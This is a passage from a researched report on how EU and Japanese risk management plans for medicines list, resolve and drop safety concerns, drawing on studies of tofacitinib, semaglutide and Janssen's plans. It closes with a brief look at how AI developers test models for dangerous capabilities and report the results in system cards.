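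Patients can still take semaglutide, and PRAC did not restrict it to particular groups. PRAC recommended adding NAION to the product information, and doctors should stop the drug in any patient who develops the condition, according to EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025).

It is unclear whether any semaglutide plan listed NAION before 2025. The Danish regulator credits side-effect reports and register studies with bringing the hazard to light, not a study that the plan had tied to the optic nerve. This is what one would expect if NAION was unlisted, but the evidence is only circumstantial. If the company had no scientific reason in 2018 to suspect harm to the optic nerve, EMA's criteria would have excluded NAION from the plan. Even listing NAION might not have brought an answer much sooner, because researchers would still have had to wait for enough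 people to take the drug.

### What the two cases can and cannot show

| Hazard | Listed beforehand? | Evidence that decided the matter | EU approval to new advice | Change for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tofacitinib: cancer | Yes | ORAL Surveillance, a main outcome | About 4 years | Four groups take it only if they have no suitable alternative |
| Tofacitinib: cardiovascular events | Yes | ORAL Surveillance, a main outcome, though the interval includes no increase | About 4 years | The same restriction |
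| Tofacitinib: lung clots | No, added in 2019 | Interim safety data from ORAL Surveillance | 2 years | Warnings, and limits on the 10 mg dose |
| Semaglutide: NAION | Not established | Register studies, trials and side-effect reports | 7 years | Warning, and stop the drug if it occurs |

Regulators warned about lung clots two years before they warned about cancer, although cancer had been on Pfizer's list since at least 2013. Listing a risk did not bring an answer sooner, but it helped researchers detect smaller increases. Because cancer and heart disease were listed as suspected risks, the trial had enough patients, a long enough follow-up and an agreed margin to test for modest increases in these common illnesses. It was not designed to test for lung clots, which came to light because the higher dose made them about six times as common. If tofacitinib had raised the rate of lung clots by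 a third, as it seems to have done for cardiovascular events, the safety board might have seen four cases against three and found no cause for concern.

The lung clot finding is also hard to classify as the result of either a targeted study or general monitoring. The safety board was watching for any harm, as general monitoring does, but it could compare randomised groups only because Pfizer was running a trial to investigate other harms. Side-effect reports alone would probably have been much worse at detecting the risk, since a clot in an elderly patient with arthritis is unsurprising.

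The EU plan was only part of the reason the trial was completed. The FDA had required the trial after approving tofacitinib in the United States in 2012, so Pfizer would have had to finish it even without the EU's request. In the EU plan it was a category 3 study, the kind with the weakest legal backing, but its completion is little evidence of whether companies finish such studies when no other regulator requires them.

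Both medicines are also included here because they eventually received a warning. A potential risk that a company listed and never resolved gets no publicity, and neither does a harm that nobody has noticed yet. Finding out how often listed questions get answered would require choosing a set of plans without regard to outcome and following every entry.

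## Reclassifying and removing entries after approval

Pfizer added lung clots to its plan for tofacitinib in 2019 because PRAC told it to. Companies can also propose changes themselves, and since EMA revised Module V in 2017 they have often proposed removing entries.

### When a company has to revise the plan

Companies once had to update their plans on a timetable agreed in advance. They no longer do, according to Pink Sheet's *An end to need for systematic updates of EU risk management plans*, and now need a new version only when something in the plan changes. Gravanis (2016), in *EMA Q&A on RMP updates for centrally authorised medicinal products*, a set of slides by an EMA official, lists the usual triggers:

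- a new indication, or a significant change to an old one
- a new dosage form or route of administration
- a new manufacturing process for a biotechnological medicine
- a clinically important change to the product information, such as a new contraindication
- a new or altered measure to reduce risk, beyond the routine ones
- a change to the studies that the authorities require

EMA can also ask for an update itself.

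In 2016, to change its safety concerns, a company normally had to apply for a type II variation, the major kind of change to an authorisation. It needed only a minor variation to move the due date of a final study report. Removing a safety concern therefore got more scrutiny than postponing the study that might resolve it, although repeated postponements can leave the concern unresolved for just as long.

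These changes affect one or two entries at a time, so EMA also advises companies to consider reviewing the whole list at the five-year renewal of the authorisation, and again when they submit the first periodic safety report after the renewal, about eight to nine years after authorisation. EMA expects the company to know the medicine's safety profile well enough by then to review the list critically.

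The authorities also start assessing applications for generics at about that time. Generic companies copy the reference medicine's list, so any entry the original company leaves on will probably appear in every generic's plan. If the original company removes an entry, the generic companies don't have to address it.

Suppose the painkiller from the earlier sections goes on sale at the start of 2027. Its first review falls around the start of 2032, a year before the final report on bleeding in patients with severe renal impairment is due. The company would have to keep that entry at the first review, but it should have the result by the second, in 2035 or 2036.

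The first review point, the routine renewal, may disappear for newer medicines. The Commission's 2023 proposal to reform EU medicines law would make most authorisations valid without a time limit from the start, though the adopted text may differ.

### The possible moves

EMA's criteria in Module V cover most of the ways an entry can be reclassified or removed. The drug company Janssen's procedure, described below, adds the case in which missing information is reclassified as a risk.

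| Category | What the company finds | What can happen to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Important potential risk | The evidence of a link with the medicine becomes stronger | It becomes an important identified risk |
| | The evidence does not support the suspicion | It comes off the list |
| | The harm affects patients less than the company expected | It comes off the list |
| | No study or monitoring is likely to reveal more | It can come off the list |
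| Missing information | The data show no difference in safety | It comes off the list |
| | The data point to an important harm | It becomes a potential or identified risk |
| | No feasible work is likely to reveal more | It can come off the list |
| Important identified risk | The company has finished its studies, and doctors take the precautions as standard practice | It can come off the list |

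EMA does not say how strong the evidence must be before a company can call a suspicion refuted. The cardiovascular result of ORAL Surveillance, for example, would not on its own confirm the suspicion about tofacitinib or justify dropping it. Many studies of modest risks will probably be similarly inconclusive, and the company and PRAC then have to argue about what to do with the entry.

A company can also remove an entry because nobody can study it. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, shows why EMA allows this. If one person in 100,000 develops it each year and a medicine doubles the rate, researchers would need to follow about 2.4 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of showing the increase. Few medicines have that many users. If the entry stayed on the list, the company would have to keep describing work that could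 not succeed.

The removal still leaves patients and doctors without an answer, which was BfArM's objection in 2016.

### How Janssen decides

EMA left companies considerable room to interpret the 2017 criteria. Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues (2022), who all work for Janssen, explain in *Risk Management Plans* how the company turned the criteria into three decision algorithms, one for each category of safety concern.

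A Janssen working group drafted the algorithms after the revision and tried them on two medicines of the same class that had been on the market for more than ten years. The two product teams reached similar decisions, which the authors take as a sign that the approach is valid. The agreement is better evidence that teams can apply the questions consistently, since two teams using the same questions could make the same mistake. Janssen approved the final versions in February 2019.

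For an important potential risk, the team works through roughly these steps:

1. It asks whether the harm would still count as important if confirmed. If not, the entry comes off.
2. It checks whether the company is doing or planning any work on the question beyond ordinary side-effect reporting and signal detection. If not, the company should start some.
3. When results arrive, it decides whether they confirm the suspicion, refute it or show that the harm matters less than expected. If they do none of these, the entry stays, and the company should change or replace any work that is inadequate.
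4. If no work could reveal more, the entry may come off, provided that the plan does not need measures to protect patients from the harm.

Missing information follows a similar path:

1. The team checks that the gap still passes the three tests for listing missing information. An entry that fails any of them comes off.
2. If the company has no suitable work under way or planned, it should start some.
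3. When results arrive, the team reclassifies the entry if they suggest an important risk, and removes it if they suggest that safety is no different.
4. If the medicine has been on the market for a reasonable time and no present or future work could settle the question, the entry comes off.

The second step in both lists is useful because it stops a company from leaving an entry on the list for years without acting on it. But it also lets the company choose between paying for a study and arguing that no study is possible.

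If the painkiller company had recruited only 40 patients with severe renal impairment by the end of 2028, it could cite the shortage as evidence that the question cannot be studied. The entry could then be dropped because the company had planned its study badly. Under Janssen's own procedure, the team should first try to replace the study, for example by adding health records from more countries. PRAC should insist on that before accepting a removal, and ask who else might have the data.

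### From 18.5 entries to 3.5

Between March 2018 and March 2020, Janssen submitted 26 revised plans for 22 medicines. The median number of safety concerns per plan fell from 18.5 before the review to 3.5 after the EU authorities had assessed the changes, and about a quarter of the medicines had at most one left. The median reduction was 87% for potential risks, 85% for identified risks and 75% for missing information.

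The new criteria seem to explain much of the reduction in Janssen's lists. If the lists had shrunk because Janssen had learned more about its medicines, the oldest medicines should have lost the most entries. But the reductions were similar whether a medicine had been on sale for less than five years or more than 15, with medians between 75% and 94%. This is weak evidence, because the youngest group had only five medicines. Esslinger and colleagues also report that missing information was often removed because it no longer met the definition.

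They give examples of the entries that Janssen removed. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their reasons.

| Entry | Reason for removing it | Did anyone answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure; anaemia | The accumulated data did not support a causal link | Yes |
| Long-term safety | Enough patients had taken the medicine for long enough | Yes |
| Use in severe renal or hepatic impairment | The kidneys or liver do little to clear the medicine | No, but there was little reason to ask it |
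| Use in children | The medicine is not authorised for them | No |
| Opportunistic infections | Janssen merged the entry with "serious infections" | It is still open under another name |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | The disease is too rare for further work to help | No |
| Use in the elderly | The illness mainly affects young people, so few elderly patients take the medicine | No |

Part of the fall from 18.5 to 3.5 comes from merging entries, which shortens a list without resolving any question. The authorities sometimes asked for entries to be merged when several harms had a similar cause and called for the same measures. They also asked for the lists of some established medicines to match those of other medicines in their class.

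The paper doesn't count entries by reason, so readers can't tell how many of the removed questions had an answer, which is the main thing an outsider would want to know. The authors had an interest in presenting the result as an improvement, since a shorter list means fewer studies for their employer to pay for. But the EU authorities, who had the safety data, accepted most of the proposals.

Janssen's experience fits a wider pattern. Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025), in *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, note that the number of safety concerns in existing EU plans fell after the 2017 revision. Their own study covers Japan, whose guideline has no criteria for removing entries.

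They followed the plans for 38 medicines with new active ingredients, all approved in Japan in the 2014 fiscal year, for eight years:

| | At approval | Still in the same category after eight years | Moved or removed | Added | Total after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important identified risks | 155 | 155 | 0 | 43, including 14 former potential risks | 198 |
| Important potential risks | 119 | 105 | 14 confirmed as identified risks | 20 | 125 |
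| Missing information | 59 | 52 | 7 removed | 3 | 55 |

No potential risk was removed from the list as refuted, though after eight years some of the suspicions were probably neither correct nor still worth pursuing. Ishiguro and colleagues suggest that the studies may have been too weak to settle whether the risks were real, because about 80% of the extra monitoring in Japan consists of studies without a comparison group. Companies may instead have had enough evidence but no rule that allowed them to remove an entry. In either case, a doctor who consulted the list in 2022 could not tell current concerns from outdated ones, which is a good argument for some kind of removal criteria.

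### What happens in Japan when a plan ends

Japan is slow to remove individual entries, but it usually ends the whole plan after a fixed period. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), Japan's medicines regulator, re-examines a new medicine, usually eight years after approval or ten for a rare disease. By then the company is supposed to have collected the missing information, among other things. If the PMDA finds no outstanding problem, the company no longer needs a plan.

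*Current situation and issues regarding termination of risk management plans in Japan* (Kameyama, Hosaka and Maeda, 2024) covers all 72 medicines with plans that had completed re-examination by March 2023. The requirement to have a plan ended for 69 of them, and the study compared their final plans with their package inserts, the official product information that Japanese doctors rely on. The inserts included every important identified risk, but 16 medicines had important potential risks that were not in the inserts, and 11 had items of missing information that were not.

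Many of the omitted entries were about illnesses that are common or slow to develop. Nine of the 29 potential risks involving cancer did not appear in the insert, and seven of those nine were for diabetes medicines. For seven diabetes medicines, the effect on cardiovascular risk was listed as missing information, but none of their inserts mentioned it. For five of these seven, the re-examination report contained no instruction to delete the entry. Some reports contained only a statement that there were no new safety concerns, or that the company would continue routine monitoring.

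Kameyama and colleagues argue that these plans should have continued because ten years or less is too short to assess cancer or cardiovascular risk. This is convincing for missing information, because PMDA's own condition was that companies had collected that information. It is less clear for every potential risk, since some suspicions probably deserved to be dropped. An entry's absence from the insert also does not show that the medicine is dangerous.

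When a plan ends, companies may also stop protections already in place. Of the 69 medicines, 43 still had extra measures to reduce risk, mostly leaflets for patients or guides for doctors. The government had not told companies whether to continue them. In an earlier survey of companies, three had stopped such measures when the plan ended and six had continued them.

Kameyama, Ide and Maeda (2026) returned to the subject in September with *Important potential risks not reflected in Japanese drug labeling*. They examined 330 plans that were still active to see how many suspected risks would no longer be visible if the plans ended. Of 772 important potential risks, 134 (17.4%) were missing from the package insert. The share missing was 28% for tumours, 33% for infections and 2% for disorders of the blood vessels.

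They classified each risk by whether the company's plan named the insert as one of its measures, instead of reading every insert. This shortcut was reasonable, since the two methods agreed on 59 of the 60 risks they checked against the inserts.

Once a Japanese plan ends, PMDA removes it from its website, so doctors cannot easily find a suspected risk that was listed only in the plan. Older versions are also hard for researchers to find. Kameyama and colleagues had to exclude 307 of 637 plans, nearly half, because the companies had revised them or PMDA had removed them within a year and the original versions were no longer public. Ishiguro and colleagues could follow their 38 medicines only because a private firm had been collecting every version since 2013.

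Japan revised its medicines law in May 2025, after a government subcommittee criticised the practice of ending all plan-based safety measures together at re-examination. The subcommittee wanted the plan to be a separate legal duty instead of a condition of approval that lapses. The revision does not specify what happens to open questions at the end of the re-examination period, so the problem could continue under the new law.

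### What a shorter list costs

Under the 2017 criteria, a company can remove an unresolved risk from an EU plan that is still in force. The 2026 study presents the EU as a better model because companies maintain their plans for as long as the medicine is on the market, but it is only partly right that unresolved risks stay visible. The EU can drop open questions one at a time, whereas Japan drops them all at re-examination.

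Since October 2023, EMA has published the main body of the risk management plan and two of its annexes for every centrally authorised medicine, both at approval and when the plan changes. Part II has a section where the company covers new and reclassified safety concerns, so someone with the right version should be able to find out what changed. The complete history is in Annex 8, a log of changes that EMA does not publish. Janssen's staff used this log to count the concerns removed from the company's own plans.

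Regulators read periodic safety reports throughout a medicine's life, so these reports might have preserved the questions dropped from the plan. But after the 2017 revision it was unclear how companies should handle the removed concerns in these reports, according to *Regulatory matters*, an article in the European Medical Writers Association's journal. EMA issued an explanatory note as a temporary solution and had to update it three times.

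EMA could keep the working list short and publish Annex 8 with a reason beside each closed entry: refuted, confirmed and managed, merged, outside the indication, or impossible to study. Companies already keep this log, so this would take little extra work. The best objection is that patients might mistake an old suspicion for a current warning and stop taking a medicine they need. Kameyama and colleagues similarly worry that if every unresolved risk went into the package insert, speculative entries could distract doctors from well-established ones. A separate log would avoid most of these problems because few patients or doctors would read it.

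The main readers would be researchers and the assessors of later medicines. A harm seen with one medicine can justify an entry for a related new one. If an older medicine's list no longer includes Guillain-Barré syndrome, the assessor of a related new medicine needs to know whether studies ruled out the risk or the company found too few patients to study it. If there were too few patients, the suspicion would still be a reason to watch the new medicine, and the two companies together might have enough patients to test it.

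## How often the listed questions get answered

Researchers have followed the lists of safety concerns for three groups of medicines, two in the EU and one in Japan. Companies had closed about a fifth of the open questions in the EU after five years, and about an eighth in Japan after eight years. New questions were added to the lists about as fast as old ones were removed.

### Forty-eight EU medicines after five years

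The main measurement comes from *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (2014), by Niels Vermeer and colleagues. Vermeer was then a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University and also assessed drug safety for the Dutch medicines regulator. The team took 48 medicines that the EU approved between 2006 and 2009 and followed each one's plan through its later versions.

The researchers chose 48 medicines that were likely to have many open questions. Some were biologicals, which are made from living sources and can have different side effects if the production process changes. The rest were conventional drugs for long-term use, which few trial patients had taken for long. The sample is therefore not typical of the medicines the EU approves.

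The first plans listed more than 600 safety concerns, with a median of 13 per medicine, according to World Pharmaceuticals, a trade magazine that interviewed Vermeer. About 74% were important potential risks or missing information, which the team called uncertainties. Five years after approval, the companies had resolved 20.7% of these uncertainties but had added new ones at a similar rate, so the total had changed little.

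The companies began with about 450 uncertainties and resolved about 90. At that pace, they would need 15 years to resolve half. After ten years, when makers of generics are often copying the list, about 63% of the original uncertainties would still be open. The pace could increase later, when long studies finish, or slow if companies settle the easy questions first.

A question counted as resolved may not have been answered. The team tracked entries in the plans, so an entry presumably counted as resolved once the company had confirmed it as an identified risk or removed it from the list. In a related study, described below, the same group treated removed entries as "resolved or sufficiently studied", although some were removed without any new data.

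The study also predates Revision 2 of Module V. Before 2017, companies often listed the groups excluded from their trials, including some that there was little reason to study, and this probably lowered the rate. Repeating the study today could give a higher rate even if companies were not answering more questions. Janssen cut its median list from 18.5 entries to 3.5, partly by removing unanswered questions, and a researcher who counted removals would record those questions as resolved.

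### Why entries left the list

The related study, *Development of safety concerns within RMPs after approval* (Vermeer, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2013), looked more closely at why entries changed. It followed 17 biologicals that the EU approved between November 2005 and December 2009, and collected every version of their plans up to the end of 2012, a median of eight updates and 59 months per medicine. The medicines in the two studies probably overlap, so the studies are not independent evidence.

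| Category at approval | Entries | Changed | Of which dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important identified risks | 49 | 3 | 3 |
| Important potential risks | 99 | 29 | 9 |
| Missing information | 103 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 251 | 43 | 20 |

The 20 potential risks that changed without being dropped moved to another category, and most presumably became identified risks. If so, more than twice as many suspicions were upheld as abandoned. This doesn't show that most suspicions are right, because a company has to act on a study that confirms a harm, but if a study finds nothing, the company and the regulators can still argue about whether the study was large enough.

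Potential risks changed about three times as often as missing information, with 8.4 changes a year per 100 entries compared with 2.7. One likely reason is that a missing information item such as "use in the elderly" has no obvious end point.

Of the 20 dropped entries, nine were removed because the company had completed a study it had promised, and three because of other studies. Four were removed without new data, and the researchers could not find the reason for the other four. So over roughly five years, studies led to the removal of 12 of the original 251 entries, about 5%.

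Meanwhile, the companies added 59 new entries. Twenty came from studies, ten from side-effect reports, nine from new indications, and the rest from other or several sources. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that the emphasis five years after approval was on new concerns rather than the original ones. This reflects partly well on the system, since studies and side-effect reports were revealing hazards that nobody had listed. But companies also had to divide their attention between new problems and old ones.

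### Thirty-eight Japanese medicines after eight years

The Japanese study by Ishiguro and colleagues covers a longer period. Over eight years, companies confirmed 14 of the 119 important potential risks and removed 7 of the 59 items of missing information. The other 157 of the 178 uncertainties stayed on the list.

| | 48 EU medicines | 17 EU biologicals | 38 Japanese medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
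| Follow-up | 5 years | About 5 years | 8 years |
| Uncertainties at approval | About 450 | 202 | 178 |
| Resolved, reclassified or dropped | 20.7% | 40 (20%) | 21 (12%) |
| New uncertainties | Added at a similar rate | 38 | 23 |

Japan's figure is lower partly because its guideline has no criteria for removing entries. That cannot be the only reason, because companies do not need removal criteria to confirm a potential risk. They confirmed 12% of the Japanese potential risks in eight years, whereas about 20% of the potential risks for the EU biologicals changed category in five. However, the medicines were different and the numbers are small.

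The lists changed more for medicines that gained another approval during the eight years. Fifteen of the 38 did, always for a new indication, and those 15 accounted for about 41 of the 52 entirely new entries and five of the seven removals. Ishiguro and colleagues suggest this is because a new indication brings more patients, and so more safety data, and because it gives the company more opportunities to revise the plan. If the second reason matters, a plan that nobody has to reopen may go out of date.

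The Japanese lists did not predict later harms very well. Companies added 43 important identified risks over the eight years, and only 14 of them had been listed as potential risks. The other 29 were unlisted at approval, as lung clots had been for tofacitinib.

Japan's regulator, the PMDA, does not publish its reasons for most of the changes, so the evidence behind them is hard to determine. Ishiguro and colleagues looked for an explanation in the regulator's reports on additional approvals and, if they found none, attributed the change to pharmacovigilance. They attribute 13 of the 14 confirmed suspicions and all seven removals to pharmacovigilance, but their method would give that result whenever the reports didn't explain a change.

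### What companies were doing about missing information

A question can stay open because a study is slow or because nobody has planned one. *Important missing information in Japan's risk management plans* (Kameyama, Ide and Maeda, July 2026) covers 330 plans that were active in May 2023. Only 101 of them listed any missing information, for a total of 199 items. For 138 items (69.3%), the plan specified work beyond routine monitoring, most often a survey in which the company collects reports on patients in ordinary care. For the other 61, the company relied on routine monitoring alone.

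The share with extra work varied considerably:

| Missing information | Items | With extra monitoring or a study | Mentioned in the package insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term use | 44 | 84% | 14% |
| Liver disorders | 24 | 58% | 79% |
| Kidney disorders | 23 | 57% | 96% |
| Pregnancy | 14 | 64% | 100% |
| Older patients | 12 | 33% | 83% |
| Different racial or ethnic origin | 8 | 100% | 0% |

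Package inserts mentioned nearly every gap in knowledge about patients with kidney disease, but companies planned extra work on little more than half of these gaps. A warning helps doctors be careful, but it will not show whether the medicine harms these patients.

Only four of the 12 items about older patients had extra work attached. Kameyama and colleagues suggest that companies may expect routine reports to suffice because enough older people will take the medicine. This is a poor reason, because doctors can easily blame a new symptom on age. Kameyama and colleagues would prefer studies with specific questions. Twelve items are too few to be sure of the exact share.

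The figure of 69.3% is the most optimistic reading, because Kameyama and colleagues counted whether a plan specified the work and did not check whether the company had started or finished it. They also left out plans that companies revised, or that the regulator removed, in the following year, so the sample leans towards plans that were not changing.

### What became of the required studies

The EU's register of post-authorisation studies gives some idea of how many studies finish. *Overview of the European post‐authorisation study register post‐authorization studies performed in Europe* (Sultana, Crisafulli and colleagues, 2022) covers every study registered up to the end of 2018. Of 1,227 observational studies, 536 (44%) had finished, 523 (43%) were under way and 168 (14%) had not started.

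These figures are not a completion rate, because many of the studies were recent and regulators required fewer than half of them. A study registered in 2017 and due in 2022, for example, was not late in 2018. Finding the completion rate would require taking all the studies required in a given year and checking each one after its deadline.

The evidence of delay is better for conditional authorisations, at least for cancer drugs. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, which compares EU and US decisions, reports that 61% of the EU obligations were completed late or were behind schedule, compared with 40% under the equivalent American route. Many of these obligations concern how well a drug works, so the result may not apply exactly to safety studies. But companies have to renew conditional authorisations every year, which puts pressure on them to finish on time, and companies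 under less pressure are probably not much more punctual.

#### From final report to regulatory decision

Even a finished study may leave no visible trace in a decision. Almas, Girardi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying regulatory outcomes of Non-interventional Post-Authorisation Safety Studies (PASS)*, took 84 finished studies that European regulators had required in risk management plans. Half used several health databases, and half were a random sample of the rest. The researchers searched PRAC's minutes and EMA's other public documents for what happened after each study:

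- They found some mention of 65 studies (77%).
- They found a regulatory outcome for 39 (46%).
- They could say with certainty that the outcome followed from the study for 23 (27%).

The 45 studies without a known outcome may well have led to decisions, because Almas and colleagues could count only what EMA had published. For 26 of them, no public source mentioned the final report. For the other 19, the sources gave too little information to tell.

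Outsiders know least about category 3 studies, which made up most of the sample. These studies are listed in the plan but are not a condition of the authorisation. The researchers found an outcome for only 34% of them, compared with 78% of the studies that were a condition or specific obligation. PRAC's comments were public for only two of the 61 category 3 studies.

The share of studies with a public outcome rose from 25% for those that finished between 2012 and 2014 to 56% for those that finished between 2018 and 2020.

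The recorded outcomes were often uninformative. For 26 of the 39 studies, the public record included a phrase such as "update of RMP" or "removal of PASS commitment" with no further detail. Removal of a commitment could mean that the company had answered the question or that regulators had let it stop trying. The product information changed after nine studies, and the authorities introduced or updated measures to reduce risk after eight. For 15 studies, the balance of benefit and risk was unchanged, which can be a satisfactory answer. One medicine was withdrawn, but Almas and colleagues could not establish that the study was the reason.

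Some of these studies could not have shown whether a suspected risk was real. Only 40 of the 84 investigated a specific safety concern, while 49 examined how doctors and patients used the medicine, and some did both. Counting the pregnant women who take a migraine tablet, for example, doesn't show whether the tablet harms their babies.

#### Problems in the protocols

Some studies had problems before they began. *Lessons learned on the design and the conduct of Post-Authorization Safety Studies* (Engel, Almas and colleagues, 2017) reviewed PRAC's comments on 189 safety studies between July 2012 and July 2015. According to Sultana and colleagues, the review identified several methodological concerns and found that companies gave little explanation of why they chose their methods or thought the study was feasible.

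*Lessons learned on the design and the conduct of European Post Authorisation Safety Studies* (Almas, 2017), a thesis on the same three years, reports that when PRAC rejected protocols, it cited inadequate design 37% of the time and feasibility 30%. Feasibility problems are easier to prevent, since a company can count the suitable patients in a database before it writes the protocol.

These rejections are partly evidence that the system works, because PRAC caught the problems before patients enrolled. But they also delay the studies, and because PRAC does not see every category 3 protocol, some weak designs probably go ahead without anyone objecting.

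Only 93 of the 189 studies were in the public register, and 43% of those 93 had a public protocol, so outsiders could read the protocols of only about 40 studies, roughly a fifth. Access had improved by the end of 2018, when the register had protocols for 63% of the observational studies that regulators had requested. Progress since then seems slow. In February 2024, the register had protocols for six in ten of the finished and ongoing studies, and results for fewer than seven in ten of the finished ones, according to BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers*. The 2024 figures include voluntary studies, so they are not directly comparable with the 2018 figure.

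### Why the lists need to be public

Measuring how many questions get answered requires the first and later versions of each plan. Vermeer's team got them from EMA. Until October 2023, other readers generally had only a summary of the plan for each centrally authorised medicine. EMA then began to publish the plans themselves, including updates, and stopped publishing the summaries.

From late 2028, researchers will be able to repeat the five-year measurement for newly approved medicines using only public documents. They can also compare the due dates in successive versions of a plan to see how often a company has moved a deadline, which nobody could check from a summary. The policy does not cover medicines that national authorities approve, which include many generics.

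Risk management plans stay secret in Canada. Lexchin (2025), in *Risk management plans and drug safety in Canada*, looked for information on all 385 new active substances that Health Canada, the country's regulator, approved between July 2015 and May 2025. Of these, 381 had a plan. For 301 of the 381 (79%), the regulator disclosed only that it had reviewed the plan and found it acceptable.

The other 80 entries were mostly vague. The most common remark was that the company needed to update or correct its plan. For the cancer drug tucatinib, the public could learn that the company would report data from particular studies, including one named trial, but not when. The entry for peginterferon beta-1a, a multiple sclerosis drug, mentioned planned activities after approval without describing them.

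Canadian patients therefore cannot find out which risks a company suspects, and researchers cannot calculate how many of those suspicions it has resolved. Outsiders also cannot tell how diligently the regulator follows the plans. Canadian companies have filed their plans voluntarily so far, but that will change on 1 April 2027. Lexchin wants Health Canada to publish the plans and their updates, and to explain how it will monitor them.

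Japan falls between the two. Its current plans are public, but its regulator's website keeps only the latest version and removes most plans after re-examination. The current lists are useful, but readers also need the old ones to check progress.

### What the low rates mean

Part of the explanation is that five years is too short for some studies. Suppose the painkiller from earlier sections goes on sale at the start of 2027, and the company delivers its study of patients with severe renal impairment on schedule at the end of 2032. A researcher who checked after five years would count the question as unresolved. Vermeer offered the same explanation for cancers, which can take longer than five years to study properly. But more time does not always help, since most of the Japanese uncertainties were still on the list after eight years.

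Weak studies are another cause. Most of the extra monitoring in Japan has no comparison group, which makes it very hard to refute a suspicion about a common illness. Similarly, only 27% of the observational studies in the EU register formally compared the medicine with another one. Many of the rest didn't need to, because they described how doctors used a medicine or how common a disease was. But a company will usually need a comparison to show that its painkiller does not cause heart attacks.

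Other questions would be hard for anyone to answer. For example, a company may have too few patients to detect a doubling of Guillain-Barré syndrome, however good its protocol. This difficulty could explain why questions about missing information are answered more slowly, but companies could equally be putting less effort into gaps than into named harms.

A question may also be answered while its entry stays on the list. Vermeer suggested that companies had sometimes added new knowledge to the product information but left the uncertainty in the plan. If this were common, patients would be better informed than one would infer from the 20.7%. Entries can also be removed without an answer, as the four biologicals entries were when they disappeared without new data. The percentage could therefore overstate or understate how much people learned.

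The evidence that lists are outdated is strongest in Japan, where companies had no criteria for removing entries and dropped no potential risk as refuted in eight years. In the EU, Revision 2 has made outdated entries easier to remove. Entries still listed are therefore more likely than in 2014 to reflect slow studies or hard questions, though nobody has published figures to confirm this.

A researcher could use the published plans to test fairly directly why entries stay open, by taking every entry still open after five years and looking up the linked study in Part III. If the study is not due yet, the question is pending. If the due date has passed and there is no report, the study is late. If there is a report, either it was inconclusive or the company has not updated the list. If there is no study, the question is being followed only through routine monitoring.

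Matching the records would take a lot of work. Almas and colleagues found that the regulators' documents gave the register number for only five of their 84 studies, so they had to search by title, acronym and protocol number. They recommend using one identifier for each study from the first request to the final decision. This would take little work and would make most of the other measurements in this section easier.

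### Does having a list make any difference?

No published study appears to have compared how quickly people learn about the risks of similar medicines with and without such a list. Vermeer told World Pharmaceuticals that the team could not compare its result with earlier practice, because nobody had systematically recorded the uncertainties before risk management plans existed. It is therefore unclear whether 20.7% is an improvement, or how large an improvement it might be.

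The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Japan. *Has risk management plan system influenced the speed of package insert revisions* (Kameyama, Hosaka and Maeda, 2024) measured how long companies took after approval to add a serious side effect to the package insert, in the ten years before Japan introduced risk management plans in April 2013 and the ten years after. The median was 32 months in both periods, with 318 additions before and 149 after.

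Of the 140 side effects added in the later period for drugs whose original list was available, only 14 had been on that list. Those 14 took a median of 35 months to reach the insert, compared with 32 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The comparison is weak evidence against the plans. It includes only harms that eventually reached the insert, so the median time might not have changed even if the plans had helped companies confirm harms that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Companies may also list the harms that are hardest to confirm, which would hide any benefit from listing them. Finally, as Kameyama and colleagues suggest, doctors who know about a suspected harm may take precautions, so fewer cases occur and the company takes longer to confirm it.

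The mix of medicines also changed. Diabetes drugs accounted for 19% of the additions after 2013 but only 5% before, and their side effects were added to the insert quickly, after a median of 17 months. This should have shortened the overall median after 2013. It didn't, so the medicines with plans may have done slightly worse than the equal medians suggest.

The finding that only 14 of 140 harms were listed is also weaker evidence against the lists than it seems. Harms that are well established at approval are normally in the insert already, so companies cannot add them later. The unlisted harms also include every other illness a medicine might cause, far more than the few on a list. Kameyama and colleagues cite another Japanese study, by Saito and Miyazaki, which found a strong relationship between the harms listed at approval and those added to the insert later. A list can therefore identify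 likely harms well and still miss most of those that eventually appear.

A better comparison will be difficult to arrange, because every new application in the EU has needed a plan since 2012. Canada might have provided one, since companies there could choose whether to file a plan, but nearly all of them did. Researchers could instead compare groups of patients within the same plans. The published versions show which groups the trials left out and which of those the company listed as missing information, so researchers could check whether the listed groups gained more safety data over the next five years than the unlisted ones.

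Companies and regulators list the gaps that worry them most, and those gaps might attract research anyway, so it is hard to tell whether listing a gap gets it studied. PRAC could avoid this problem by drawing lots when assessors cannot agree whether a gap is worth listing. Routine monitoring would continue for listed and unlisted gaps, so patients would lose little protection. Following a few hundred such cases for five or ten years would probably show more about the value of listing a gap than any existing study.

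## What AI developers now have to say about untested capabilities

EU law makes drug companies write down their open questions, so researchers can measure how often the companies answer them. AI developers publish reports on their most capable models, but these mostly describe the tests the developers ran. The main laws on such models in the EU, California and New York do not require developers to list what they left untested.

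### How developers look for dangerous capabilities

Nobody programs a large AI model's abilities into it one by one. The model acquires them in training, and its developer finds out what it can do by trying it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which offers developers a way to comply with EU law on general-purpose AI, includes these methods among its examples:

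- Question sets test knowledge, for instance of how to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory.
- In task-based evaluations, the model gets a computer and a goal, such as stealing a file from a simulated network.
- In red-teaming, people try to make the model do harmful things, much as an attacker would.
- In human uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and without it, much as a drug trial compares a medicine with a placebo.

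Developers usually set thresholds in advance and add safeguards if a model reaches one. They report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Each developer chooses its own format.

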